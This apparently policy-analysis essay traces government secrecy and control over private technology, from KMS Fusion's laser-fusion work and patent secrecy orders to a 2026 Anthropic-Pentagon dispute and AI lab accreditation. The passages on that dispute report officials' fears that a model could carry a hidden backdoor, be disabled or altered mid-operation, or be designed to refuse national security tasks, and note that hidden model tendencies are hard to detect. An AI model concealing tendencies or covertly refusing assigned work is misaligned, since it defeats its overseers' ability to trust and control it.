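In laser fusion, powerful lasers heat the outside of a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel, called a target. The surface blasts outward, which crushes the rest until some of the atoms fuse and release energy. A hydrogen bomb also crushes its fuel, so the AEC regarded much of this research as Restricted Data. *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF* (Nuckolls, 2007) traces the first target designs to 1960 and 1961 at Livermore, a government weapons laboratory in California. Livermore had a classified laser-fusion program by 1963, according to *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024).

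Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, came to the idea by another route. Scienceline, summarizing a talk by the historian Alex Wellerstein, reports that the AEC sent Brueckner to a Soviet fusion conference in 1968 and showed no interest in the ideas he brought back. The Department of Defense funded his theoretical studies instead. When his computer simulations looked promising, he turned to Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a physicist and entrepreneur who ran KMS Industries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The company formed a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, to pursue the work with private money.

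The AEC held that KMS was producing Restricted Data, regardless of who paid for it. In about 1971, the two sides agreed that KMS could continue at its own expense, but with cleared staff and under the commission's secrecy rules. *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) covers trouble over security clearances as well as the company's dealings with the AEC.

These terms put KMS under the control of a competitor, because the commission ran a larger laser-fusion program of its own and also decided what KMS could disclose. KMS needed to tell investors enough to keep them investing, and Siegel was confident. The New York Sun's *The Hottest Story Ever Told* reports that KMS said it could make a working fusion reactor within five years, and that its stock soared. Outside scientists could not properly check this claim while much of the physics was classified.

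In May 1974 KMS reported that it had produced neutrons from fusion by crushing a pellet with a laser, which it presented as a first. Its lasers struck the pellet directly. LastTechAge's *KMS Fusion* (2015) contrasts this with Livermore's indirect approach, in which lasers heat the inside of a small metal container and the resulting X-rays crush the pellet. The indirect design is closer to a bomb, and the government kept it secret for longer.

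Siegel ran short of money and asked Congress for help. He had a stroke while testifying to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and died on March 14, 1975. KMS Fusion then became a government contractor. For about 15 years it mainly did federal research and made fuel pellets, until it lost that work to a competitor around 1990.

The encyclopedia article *Kip Siegel* says that federal agents raided KMS Fusion and confiscated its materials because all information on nuclear energy belonged to the government. This account relies on one unnamed source at the University of Michigan. It is hard to reconcile with the company's long later work as a federal contractor, and it misstates the law, because Restricted Data can be privately owned.

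The secrecy rules took away some of KMS's freedom and probably deterred some investors, but they do not explain why it never built a reactor. The government declassified most laser-fusion physics in stages between 1972 and the early 1990s, and no company has yet built a fusion power plant. Livermore first got more energy out of a pellet than its lasers delivered in December 2022, nearly half a century after Siegel's death, using a laser far larger than any KMS could have afforded.

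### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private technology outside the nuclear field. The patent office screens applications and shows sensitive ones to defense agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent, even if the inventor never took government money.

The strictness of the orders varies. Some forbid only exports and leave room for ordinary business disclosures, while others require the inventor to protect the application like any classified document. An order lasts one year, but Federal Register (2025) confirms that an agency can have it renewed each year if the national interest still requires it. The patent office's figures, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* compiles, show a sharp recent rise in new orders:

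| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were export-control orders and 94 required classified handling. The Navy asked for 168, nearly half, and the NSA for two. The patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports in *Your patent sucks* that fiscal 2025 had 18 new orders on private inventors and a total of 6,543 orders in effect.

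An inventor who breaks an order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Hansen explains that inventors can petition the patent office and appeal within the government but cannot ask a court to lift the order. They can sue for compensation, but must prove what the invention would have earned, which is hard for a product that was never sold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page lists one such case, in which two inventors sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000.

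Critics question whether all of these rules are constitutional. The Federation of American Scientists calls orders on private inventors "constitutionally suspect" because they restrain private speech before it happens. A law review note, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), traces the act to wartime rules that Congress extended into peacetime.

The act applies only to patent applicants, so AI labs can easily avoid it by keeping their model weights and training methods as trade secrets. A lab that tried to patent a new codebreaking technique, however, could receive a secrecy order.

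### How far the comparison with AI holds

The strongest point in favor of the comparison is the small number of companies. The AEC dealt with four centrifuge companies and one laser-fusion company, and the government would deal with a similarly small number of frontier labs. It could negotiate with each lab separately, as the AEC did with KMS.

The legal basis for secrecy is much weaker for AI than for nuclear research. Congress passed a statute that named nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear power, but no statute names AI in this way. A law that covered "all data" on AI would reach university courses and spam filters. The rule for new enrichment methods would be a better model, because it leaves research open until a method shows a defined potential. An AI version might apply once a model could, for example, find and exploit serious software flaws without help. Officials would still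 need an agreed test of that ability, as they would for a licensing system.

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI in one narrow area. Its definition of Restricted Data covers data on the design of nuclear weapons regardless of source, so a private model that derived unpublished weapon physics could produce such data. It is unclear whether the model's weights would then be secret too, and under the current rule the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy would have to decide that in writing.

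In the 1960s the government owned all three American enrichment plants, and there was no private market to disrupt. The four companies lost their investment and their prospects. A frontier lab ordered to stop would lose an existing business, and its customers would lose a service they rely on. The lab could also demand a great deal of compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

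The government also had its own nuclear program, with more expertise than any company. When the four companies stopped, American centrifuge research continued at Union Carbide and Garrett. No government program could take over frontier AI research if officials stopped it at the labs today, so officials have far more reason to regulate the companies than to exclude them.

Khan had stolen centrifuge designs, but Pakistan still needed specialized metals, foreign suppliers and years of work before it could enrich uranium. Someone who steals model weights has a finished product that needs only suitable chips, so one theft does more damage. But the weights sit in a few large files that a lab can guard, whereas centrifuge expertise was spread among engineers in several countries. Secrecy rules might therefore protect a particular model better than they protected the centrifuge. They would do much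 less to stop foreign labs from developing the same ability on their own, just as classification at Livermore did not stop Brueckner from arriving at the same ideas independently.

The comparison is weakest on speed. The AEC had years to decide what to do about centrifuges, and roughly two years passed between Brueckner's approach to Siegel and an agreement with KMS. A frontier model can become obsolete in that time. Secrecy can also slow the research it protects. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that compartmentalization had kept wartime scientists from learning for months that a uranium bomb was feasible. He thought the United States might otherwise have had the bomb before the invasion of Europe. A lab whose teams needed permission to share results might fall behind a foreign competitor without that restriction.

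### Could officials classify a privately trained model?

Without a new statute, officials would have to rely on Executive Order 13526, which would require them to show that the government owned or controlled the model, or that it was produced by or for the government. The model would probably fall within the order's list of subjects, which includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security. An official could also plausibly argue that the theft of a model skilled at hacking would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

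The argument that the order covers a private model depends on the word "control", which the order defines as an agency's authority to regulate access to information. The government recently used such authority over privately owned AI when the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a license to release two models to foreigners. The Brennan Center thought the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI. In NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued the same month, the administration sought a federal veto over material changes to AI systems on which the military depends. Taking these powers together, an official could conclude that the model is under government control.

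The argument has a serious flaw, because the order's definition refers to the authority of the agency that "originates" the information, and no agency originated a lab's commercial weights. The history of nuclear regulation also counts against it. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to protect power companies' own plans for guarding reactors against sabotage. It had authority to classify government security programs, but these were private plans, so it asked Congress for a new power, which it got in 1980. The commission already licensed those reactors, so it would not have needed the law if regulating a company were enough to control its information.

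An executive order directs federal agencies and people who have agreed to its terms. A researcher who has never held a clearance or signed a government nondisclosure agreement has not agreed to them. The president could rewrite the order to cover private AI, but if a company objected, a court would probably ask which statute let him apply it to that company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

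On the present text the second argument is stronger, at least for weights that a lab trained with its own money and data. But a copy of a model that a lab adapts on Secret reports probably counts as produced for the government, as does the government's own assessment of a commercial model. The Brennan Center describes the June 2026 scheme for early access as a route to classified testing, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the handling of trade secrets and model weights among the terms still to be settled. A lab could submit an unclassified model and receive a classified report on the model's weaknesses that most of the lab's engineers could not read.

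When classification law does not cover private research, officials can still ask researchers to restrict it voluntarily. Quist cites a 1982 observation by the philosopher Sissela Bok that the NSA had tried to extend the "born secret" idea to cryptography through voluntary agreement rather than legislation. The NSA's reported request this year that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pause sensitive cryptography research looks like the same approach. Unlike the centrifuge companies, the AI labs probably do not need the government's permission to resume their work unless a contract requires it.

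## How companies and government come to depend on each other

The labs that reportedly paused cryptography research for the NSA may have decided that a dispute with the government would hurt them more than complying. How much more depends partly on how dependent each side is on the other, meaning how much it would lose if the other withdrew. A side loses less if it can quickly find a replacement. A government can also do more than withdraw its own business, for example by ordering other companies not to deal with the company in dispute.

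### Revenue from the government

Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, made 73 percent of its $71 billion in 2024 sales to the US government, according to its annual report. Nearly all the rest went to foreign customers, and the government can block weapons exports. If the government stopped buying, the company could not survive in its present form.

A break with Lockheed would seriously harm the Pentagon too. Only Lockheed makes the F-35 fighter, and GAO reported in 2023 that the military lacked technical data it would need to take over more of the aircraft's maintenance. Both sides therefore have strong reasons to settle their disputes.

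The leading AI labs earn most of their money outside government. In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. The ceilings on those two companies' agreements total $400 million, or 0.4 percent of that figure.

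The actual share from these agreements was probably lower. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and Anthropic's agreement ran for two years. If both companies collected the full amount evenly over two years, the yearly share would be 0.2 percent. But the sum leaves out sales to other agencies or through contractors, and the agreements of May 2026, for which DefenseScoop gives no prices. Even if these omitted sales and agreements together came to ten times the 2025 ceilings, the government's share would be about 4 percent.

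Some smaller AI companies depend more heavily on government business, as Lockheed does. Ask Sage, which sells software that lets officials use commercial AI models on restricted data, does about 65 percent of its business with the Pentagon, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

| Company | Share of revenue | Source of the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 73% | All US government sales, 2024 |
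| Ask Sage | About 65% | Pentagon sales, as reported in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | At most 0.4% | Their 2025 Pentagon agreements, against revenue in July 2026 |

### Leverage beyond the contract

A frontier lab could lose 0.4 percent of its revenue without much difficulty, so the government's threat to stop buying is weak on its own. Officials have several other ways to pressure a lab.

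The government's strongest leverage over an AI lab may be its influence over the lab's customers and suppliers, since most large American technology companies sell something to the Pentagon. Anthropic, for example, relies on Amazon and Google for much of its computing capacity, and both work for the military. If the Pentagon made its contractors choose between it and a lab, the lab could lose its data centers and many of its customers, even if those companies had no complaint about the lab.

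Labs also depend on federal decisions to expand. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced AI chips, so OpenAI's planned data center campus in Abu Dhabi needs the department's approval. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge and Paducah, where the government once enriched uranium. A company that builds there gets space and access to power that are scarce elsewhere, but it has to lease the land from the government.

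The value of government threat intelligence is harder to judge, because if officials stopped sharing it, a lab might not find out what it had missed until someone stole its models.

A lab also faces legal risk unrelated to its contracts. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry to serve national defense, and officials threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. That June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, affecting far more business than any Pentagon contract.

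These powers are less dependable than a customer's freedom to stop buying, because officials have to find a statute that fits and the company can sue. Using them may also hurt the government, which wants American labs to stay ahead of foreign ones.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested much of this. The most detailed account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

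Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. DCSA granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, at least three times as long as Fletcher estimates for a company without foreign ownership problems. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically, because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

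In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for all military and civilian staff. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do.

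The Pentagon replied that Congress and the courts set the limits on the military, and that a supplier should not add its own. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the talks, later said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier in the middle of an operation. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the restrictions.

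On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since a company officials may compel to help is presumably essential rather than dangerous.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. When the US war with Iran began the next day, the military was still using software from a company it had just declared a security risk.

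The formal designation followed in early March. The 2010 statute that Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. DefenseScoop notes that officials typically reserve the label for foreign adversaries. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use." The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, whose model was already on those networks, was not among them. The announcement covered Impact Level 6 and an Impact Level 7 for Top Secret and other highly sensitive work. DISA's published cloud guide does not include Level 7. DefenseScoop could not establish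 whether all eight already had authorization at those levels.

### Two rulings on the same company

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, one of which can be challenged only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | A 2010 defense procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
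| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: most of the measures were unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Practical effect | Protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar its use on defense work |

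Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. By the time of the ruling, the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic might interfere with Claude through a hidden "backdoor". Nobody disputed by then that a copy of Claude does not change once the Pentagon has it, or that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company.

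The D.C. Circuit majority gave that argument more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had raised the point at the hearing in May, saying it hardly mattered which model the Pentagon was using because it would need a very different one three months later. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

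Katsas identified a real weakness in relying on outside AI companies. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but researchers have no reliable way to find all of a model's hidden tendencies. The same concern would apply to any supplier, even one that accepted the Pentagon's terms. The government argued in California that Anthropic could secretly alter its model regardless of what its contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company.

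Supporters of the Pentagon's position also deny that the dispute was about speech. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so this argument justifies ending the Pentagon's contract much better than it justifies banning everyone else's contracts with the company.

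On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not reported a decision on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

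### What the exclusion cost each side

Anthropic's direct loss was small, since its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. But it estimated that the full set of measures, including the ban on contractors, would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone. If that means at least $2 billion, the expected loss was at least ten times the agreement's maximum value.

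That estimate comes from a company trying to persuade a judge, and the March injunction prevented most of the harm. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since February. Lin attributed the company's relative health to her injunction.

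Anthropic's lasting loss is access to defense work. MeriTalk reported that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, leaving in place a rule that blocks contractors from using Claude on defense contracts. Anthropic's competitors have been gaining experience on classified networks since then. If Anthropic regained eligibility next year, it would have to displace models that military staff already knew.

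The Pentagon lost time and flexibility. On March 5 its chief information officer gave offices 180 days, or until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved, including all work on Maven, the Palantir system that analyzes intelligence for the military, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, dates the end of Pentagon use to early October, seven months after the designation.

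None of these accounts quantifies the losses from the move. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he had led the exclusion and so had a strong reason to call it a success. An unnamed official told Vincent that a job that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not yet allow AI agents or links to other software, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

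Other agencies and contractors were also affected. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Trade associations said that contracts had been canceled and that some companies did not know how to treat products containing work done with Claude.

Meanwhile, parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model. In April the company offered Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to government partners for cyber defense. Lin cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying it around that time. Officials could replace Claude for ordinary analysis, but Mythos evidently offered something they could not get as easily elsewhere.

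### Building classified systems on one supplier's model

Claude reached the classified networks first, through a 2024 partnership between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Palantir and Amazon already ran software and cloud services there, so Anthropic did not have to build its own. By the end of 2025 other labs' models were also on GenAI.mil, but only Claude was used in classified work. Michael later said that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake for the Pentagon, regardless of any dispute with the supplier. Depending on any single lab could have caused the same problem if its models had stopped improving.

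Lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier, builds up in steps. An office gets one model approved and designs its work around it. Staff learn which questions the model answers well, and contractors connect it to their own databases. A competitor's model then has to pass the same approvals and match the first model on tasks that suit the first model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model for security and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. They have to do this even when the new model comes from the same lab, because Claude models cannot be updated like ordinary software.

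For the same reason, the Pentagon depends on a lab mainly for its next model. Anthropic could not have turned off the copy the military already had, so refusing to cooperate would not have stopped work immediately. But METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. A supplier that withheld a year of progress would leave the military with software far behind what its rivals could buy. NSPM-11 demands that no company disable a system on which the military depends, but it does not oblige anyone to deliver a successor.

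The agreements of May 2026 are the Pentagon's main answer to the risk of depending on one AI company. Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that access to several models guards against lock-in and lets users compare them. Having several suppliers also weakens each lab's bargaining position. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and by May he could point to signed agreements.

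Having eight suppliers gives the Pentagon only limited protection. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle run clouds that other companies' models need, and nearly all of the eight use Nvidia's chips. Moving Maven from Claude to other models took months, and Palantir still owns Maven itself. If the Pentagon broke with Palantir, it would have to replace the platform analysts use to reach every model. The Pentagon also has no substitute for the frontier labs as a group. Its position against Anthropic was strong because other labs accepted the "lawful use" terms, and it would have been much weaker if all of them had refused.

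### Whether accreditation favors established companies

Companies pay for accreditation before it brings in any revenue, which favors those that can afford to wait. Anthropic needed 18 months to get its facility clearance. A startup with a year's cash might run out before then, even if its model were better. Large companies also have more influence over the rules. For example, senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic advised on the SL5 draft.

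The defense industry shows how few suppliers a government can end up with. A February 2022 Pentagon report found that the number of main aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five, and the number of companies making tactical missiles from 13 to three. Military budgets shrank after the Cold War, and at a dinner in 1993 the deputy defense secretary, William Perry, told industry executives that many of their companies would have to disappear. Mergers followed, with the government's encouragement, and security rules did not cause most of the decline.

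Rocket launches provide better evidence about accreditation itself. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed combined their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance, which then had almost no competition for launching the military's largest satellites. SpaceX could not bid until the Air Force had certified its Falcon 9 rocket. In 2014 SpaceX sued over a large order the Air Force had given United Launch Alliance without competition. The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 in May 2015, after a certification process of about two years, and SpaceX then took a large share of the work at lower prices. Certification had protected United Launch Alliance, but it also gave SpaceX a defined test to pass, and SpaceX was hard to exclude once it had passed.

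SpaceX had a wealthy founder and commercial customers to pay its bills while it waited. Few startups have either. Still, Reflection, a young company that develops openly available models, was among the eight companies in May. The Pentagon's wish for more than one supplier can therefore reduce the advantage of being first.

Accreditation would probably do little to reduce the number of frontier labs, because the cost of training a leading model already keeps most companies out. It could matter much more for the businesses around those labs. A company that depends on one customer can lose business when that customer builds its own version. Ask Sage had customers in 27 federal agencies when BigBear.ai, a larger defense technology company, agreed to buy it for $250 million in November 2025. The next month the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, and Ask Sage's founder told German that new government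 subscriptions had leveled off since January.

Shared facilities would let smaller companies enter the classified market sooner. A new lab can offer its model through an accredited cloud, as Anthropic did in 2024, and use safeguards that the cloud company has already paid for. The government gets more models to choose from, but the lab needs the cloud company's consent as well as the Pentagon's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop models of their own, so a new lab might have to rent access from a competitor.

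## Does accreditation shift control over frontier AI?

A company can depend on the government without letting it make every decision. Lockheed Martin earns most of its money from the US government, but its shareholders still elect its board and its executives still decide which contracts to bid for. It helps to split control into separate powers when judging what accreditation would take from a frontier lab, because officials could gain one without the others.

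### The powers that make up control

| Power | Who normally holds it | How the government could intervene in 2026 without accrediting the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | The lab's executives | Agencies have no established power, though a court could order a halt |
| Decide when to release a model | The lab's executives | Apply export controls, or ask for a delay |
| Choose customers | The lab | Require licenses for foreign customers, or ask to approve an early-access list |
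| Hire | The lab | Refuse visas, or require export licenses before foreign staff see a model |
| Change owners | Shareholders and the board | Block a foreign purchase after a CFIUS review, or a merger that would harm competition |
| Leave the arrangement | The lab, by ending a contract | Exclude the lab from other federal work |

Someone outside the executive branch may be the first to test the power in the top row. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in November, citing the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe. A judge who granted the freeze would stop work that no agency now has clear authority to stop.

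Each power can shift to officials in two ways. Officials may gain the legal right to decide, or the lab may keep that right but find it too damaging to use against officials' wishes. The second shift is harder to see because a lab that expects trouble may comply before anyone threatens it.

### The argument that accreditation shifts control

The case for expecting a shift has four premises:

1. Frontier labs will need accreditation.
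2. The government can withhold it.
3. Losing it, or waiting for it, is costly.
4. Officials will use that power for ends beyond security.

If all four hold, an accredited lab will end up doing what officials want on matters that have nothing to do with theft.

The first premise is doubtful today. Few of a lab's customers ask whether it holds a facility clearance, and OpenAI and Anthropic could give up their 2025 Pentagon agreements with little loss of revenue. A lab worried about espionage could follow the SL5 draft and certify its own buildings.

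The need could still grow for reasons unrelated to sales. Some SL5 protections, such as the strongest encryption devices, are hard to get without the government's help. Another reason is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which tells agencies to keep secret the test that decides which models qualify for early government review, and to share the results with developers "as appropriate". A lab that wants to know the threshold before it spends months on a model will need some cleared employees. It may not need a cleared building, since officials could brief those employees in a government office.

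The second premise is stronger. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that outside reviewers should generally leave the decision to the executive branch. The worker in that case, who was employed at a submarine base, could appeal within the Navy, but a company appears to have no such appeal. An agency could keep a lab out by not sponsoring it.

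However, DCSA's rules allow it to take a clearance away only for reasons connected with protecting classified information. An official who wanted to punish a lab by removing its clearance would have to persuade career inspectors to find a security failure. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which had a Top Secret facility clearance, through procurement statutes instead. The reason may be that the clearance system is hard to misuse, but it is at least as likely that officials had a quicker tool.

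### What a lab would lose

The cost of a refusal depends on whether a lab needs accreditation only to sell to the government or to operate at all. Suppose a lab earns $50 billion a year, including $100 million from an accredited enclave. If it needs accreditation only for government sales, losing accreditation would cost it 0.2 percent of its revenue.

Now suppose that a law forbids the lab to train its next model without accreditation, and that the model would raise revenue by 10 percent. Each month of delay would cost about $417 million, or more than four years of income from the enclave. The 10 percent is invented, but the other figures roughly match the scale of a leading lab and its Pentagon agreement in 2026. The calculation leaves out revenue from customers who switch to a competitor during the delay and never return.

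The lab could answer that the government needs it too, as the slow replacement of Claude showed. That need gives a lab bargaining power only while officials have no good alternative, so officials have a reason to bargain with labs one at a time.

### Ends beyond security

The fourth premise is about how officials behave, so it cannot be judged from the rules of an accreditation scheme. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration that vets models before release can extract concessions from labs, because they need its approval to earn revenue from those models. The concessions might serve the public at first and later become a way to restrict speech.

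*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. Or a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor, perhaps a company in which his family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened.

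The real record is mixed. In the Anthropic dispute, one court saw punishment for criticism where another accepted a security reason.

The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June is weaker evidence of an ulterior motive because officials were reacting to a security problem, though they may have overreacted. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

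The terms for lifting the controls were more open-ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, limit Mythos 5 to approved American organizations and coordinate with the government on future models. All of these terms concern security, but the last gave officials a part in decisions about models that did not yet exist, although the dispute was about one flaw.

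A lab could also lose freedom even when every official acts in good faith. The Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy rules let a competing program decide what KMS Fusion could tell its investors, without anyone having to abuse them. The best protection, whether or not officials act in good faith, is to limit the grounds for refusal and let courts review refusals. Facility clearances already limit the grounds, but court review of them is weak.

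### Four forms of accreditation

The four premises carry very different weight in the following cases. The third column assumes a contract with no terms on releases, and the fourth assumes a law that covers only theft and sabotage.

| Power | Small accredited enclave | Main training cluster, as a contract term | Required by law above a capability threshold | Classified weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
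| Stop a training run | Lab | Lab, though approvals could delay changes to the cluster | Government can prevent or suspend runs above the threshold | Government |
| Decide release | Lab, except for the government's copy | Lab | Lab in law, but delays could give officials a say | Government |
| Choose customers | Lab, outside the enclave | Lab, if its sales methods meet the security terms | Lab, within security limits | Government |
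| Hire | Lab, but enclave staff need clearances | Lab, with extra vetting for cluster staff | Lab, with whatever vetting the law requires | Lab, from people the government clears |
| Change owners | Shareholders, subject to foreign-ownership rules | Much the same, plus any contract terms | Shareholders, perhaps with official approval | Shareholders, subject to strict foreign-ownership rules |
| Leave | End the contract and return secrets | End the contract and keep the models | Train smaller models or move abroad | Almost impossible |

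Accrediting an enclave shifts very little control over frontier AI. Under the ownership remedies, the lab may have to accept a cleared outside director or bar a foreign director from classified information, but neither requirement affects the commercial model.

Accrediting the main cluster gives the government information more than power. Inspectors would learn when a large run starts and roughly how big it is. The contract might not let them stop the run, but officials with other powers, such as those who apply export controls, could use what the inspectors learned. The lab could also end the contract and keep training on the same machines the next day.

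The four-premise argument is strongest when accreditation is legally required, because a lab could not refuse it and continue operating. Frontier models become outdated so quickly that an official who can postpone a decision indefinitely has a veto in practice. Congress could weaken that veto by setting a deadline after which approval is automatic, listing the permitted reasons for refusal and providing a fast appeal. Without those limits, a law on physical and network security could give officials control over model releases.

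Classification would shift almost all control to the government. A founder without a clearance could lose access to the company's own model, and sales to the public would end. Officials would probably need a new statute, and the courts might not accept all of it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. If they are right, Congress could more easily classify a finished model than the methods behind it, even though the methods would let another lab build the same model.

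### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 some of these powers moved toward the government without any of the four arrangements. Executive Order 14409 provides for a review that works in this way:

1. Security agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them, and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks whether its model crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
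3. If the model is a "covered frontier model", the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model before the public does.

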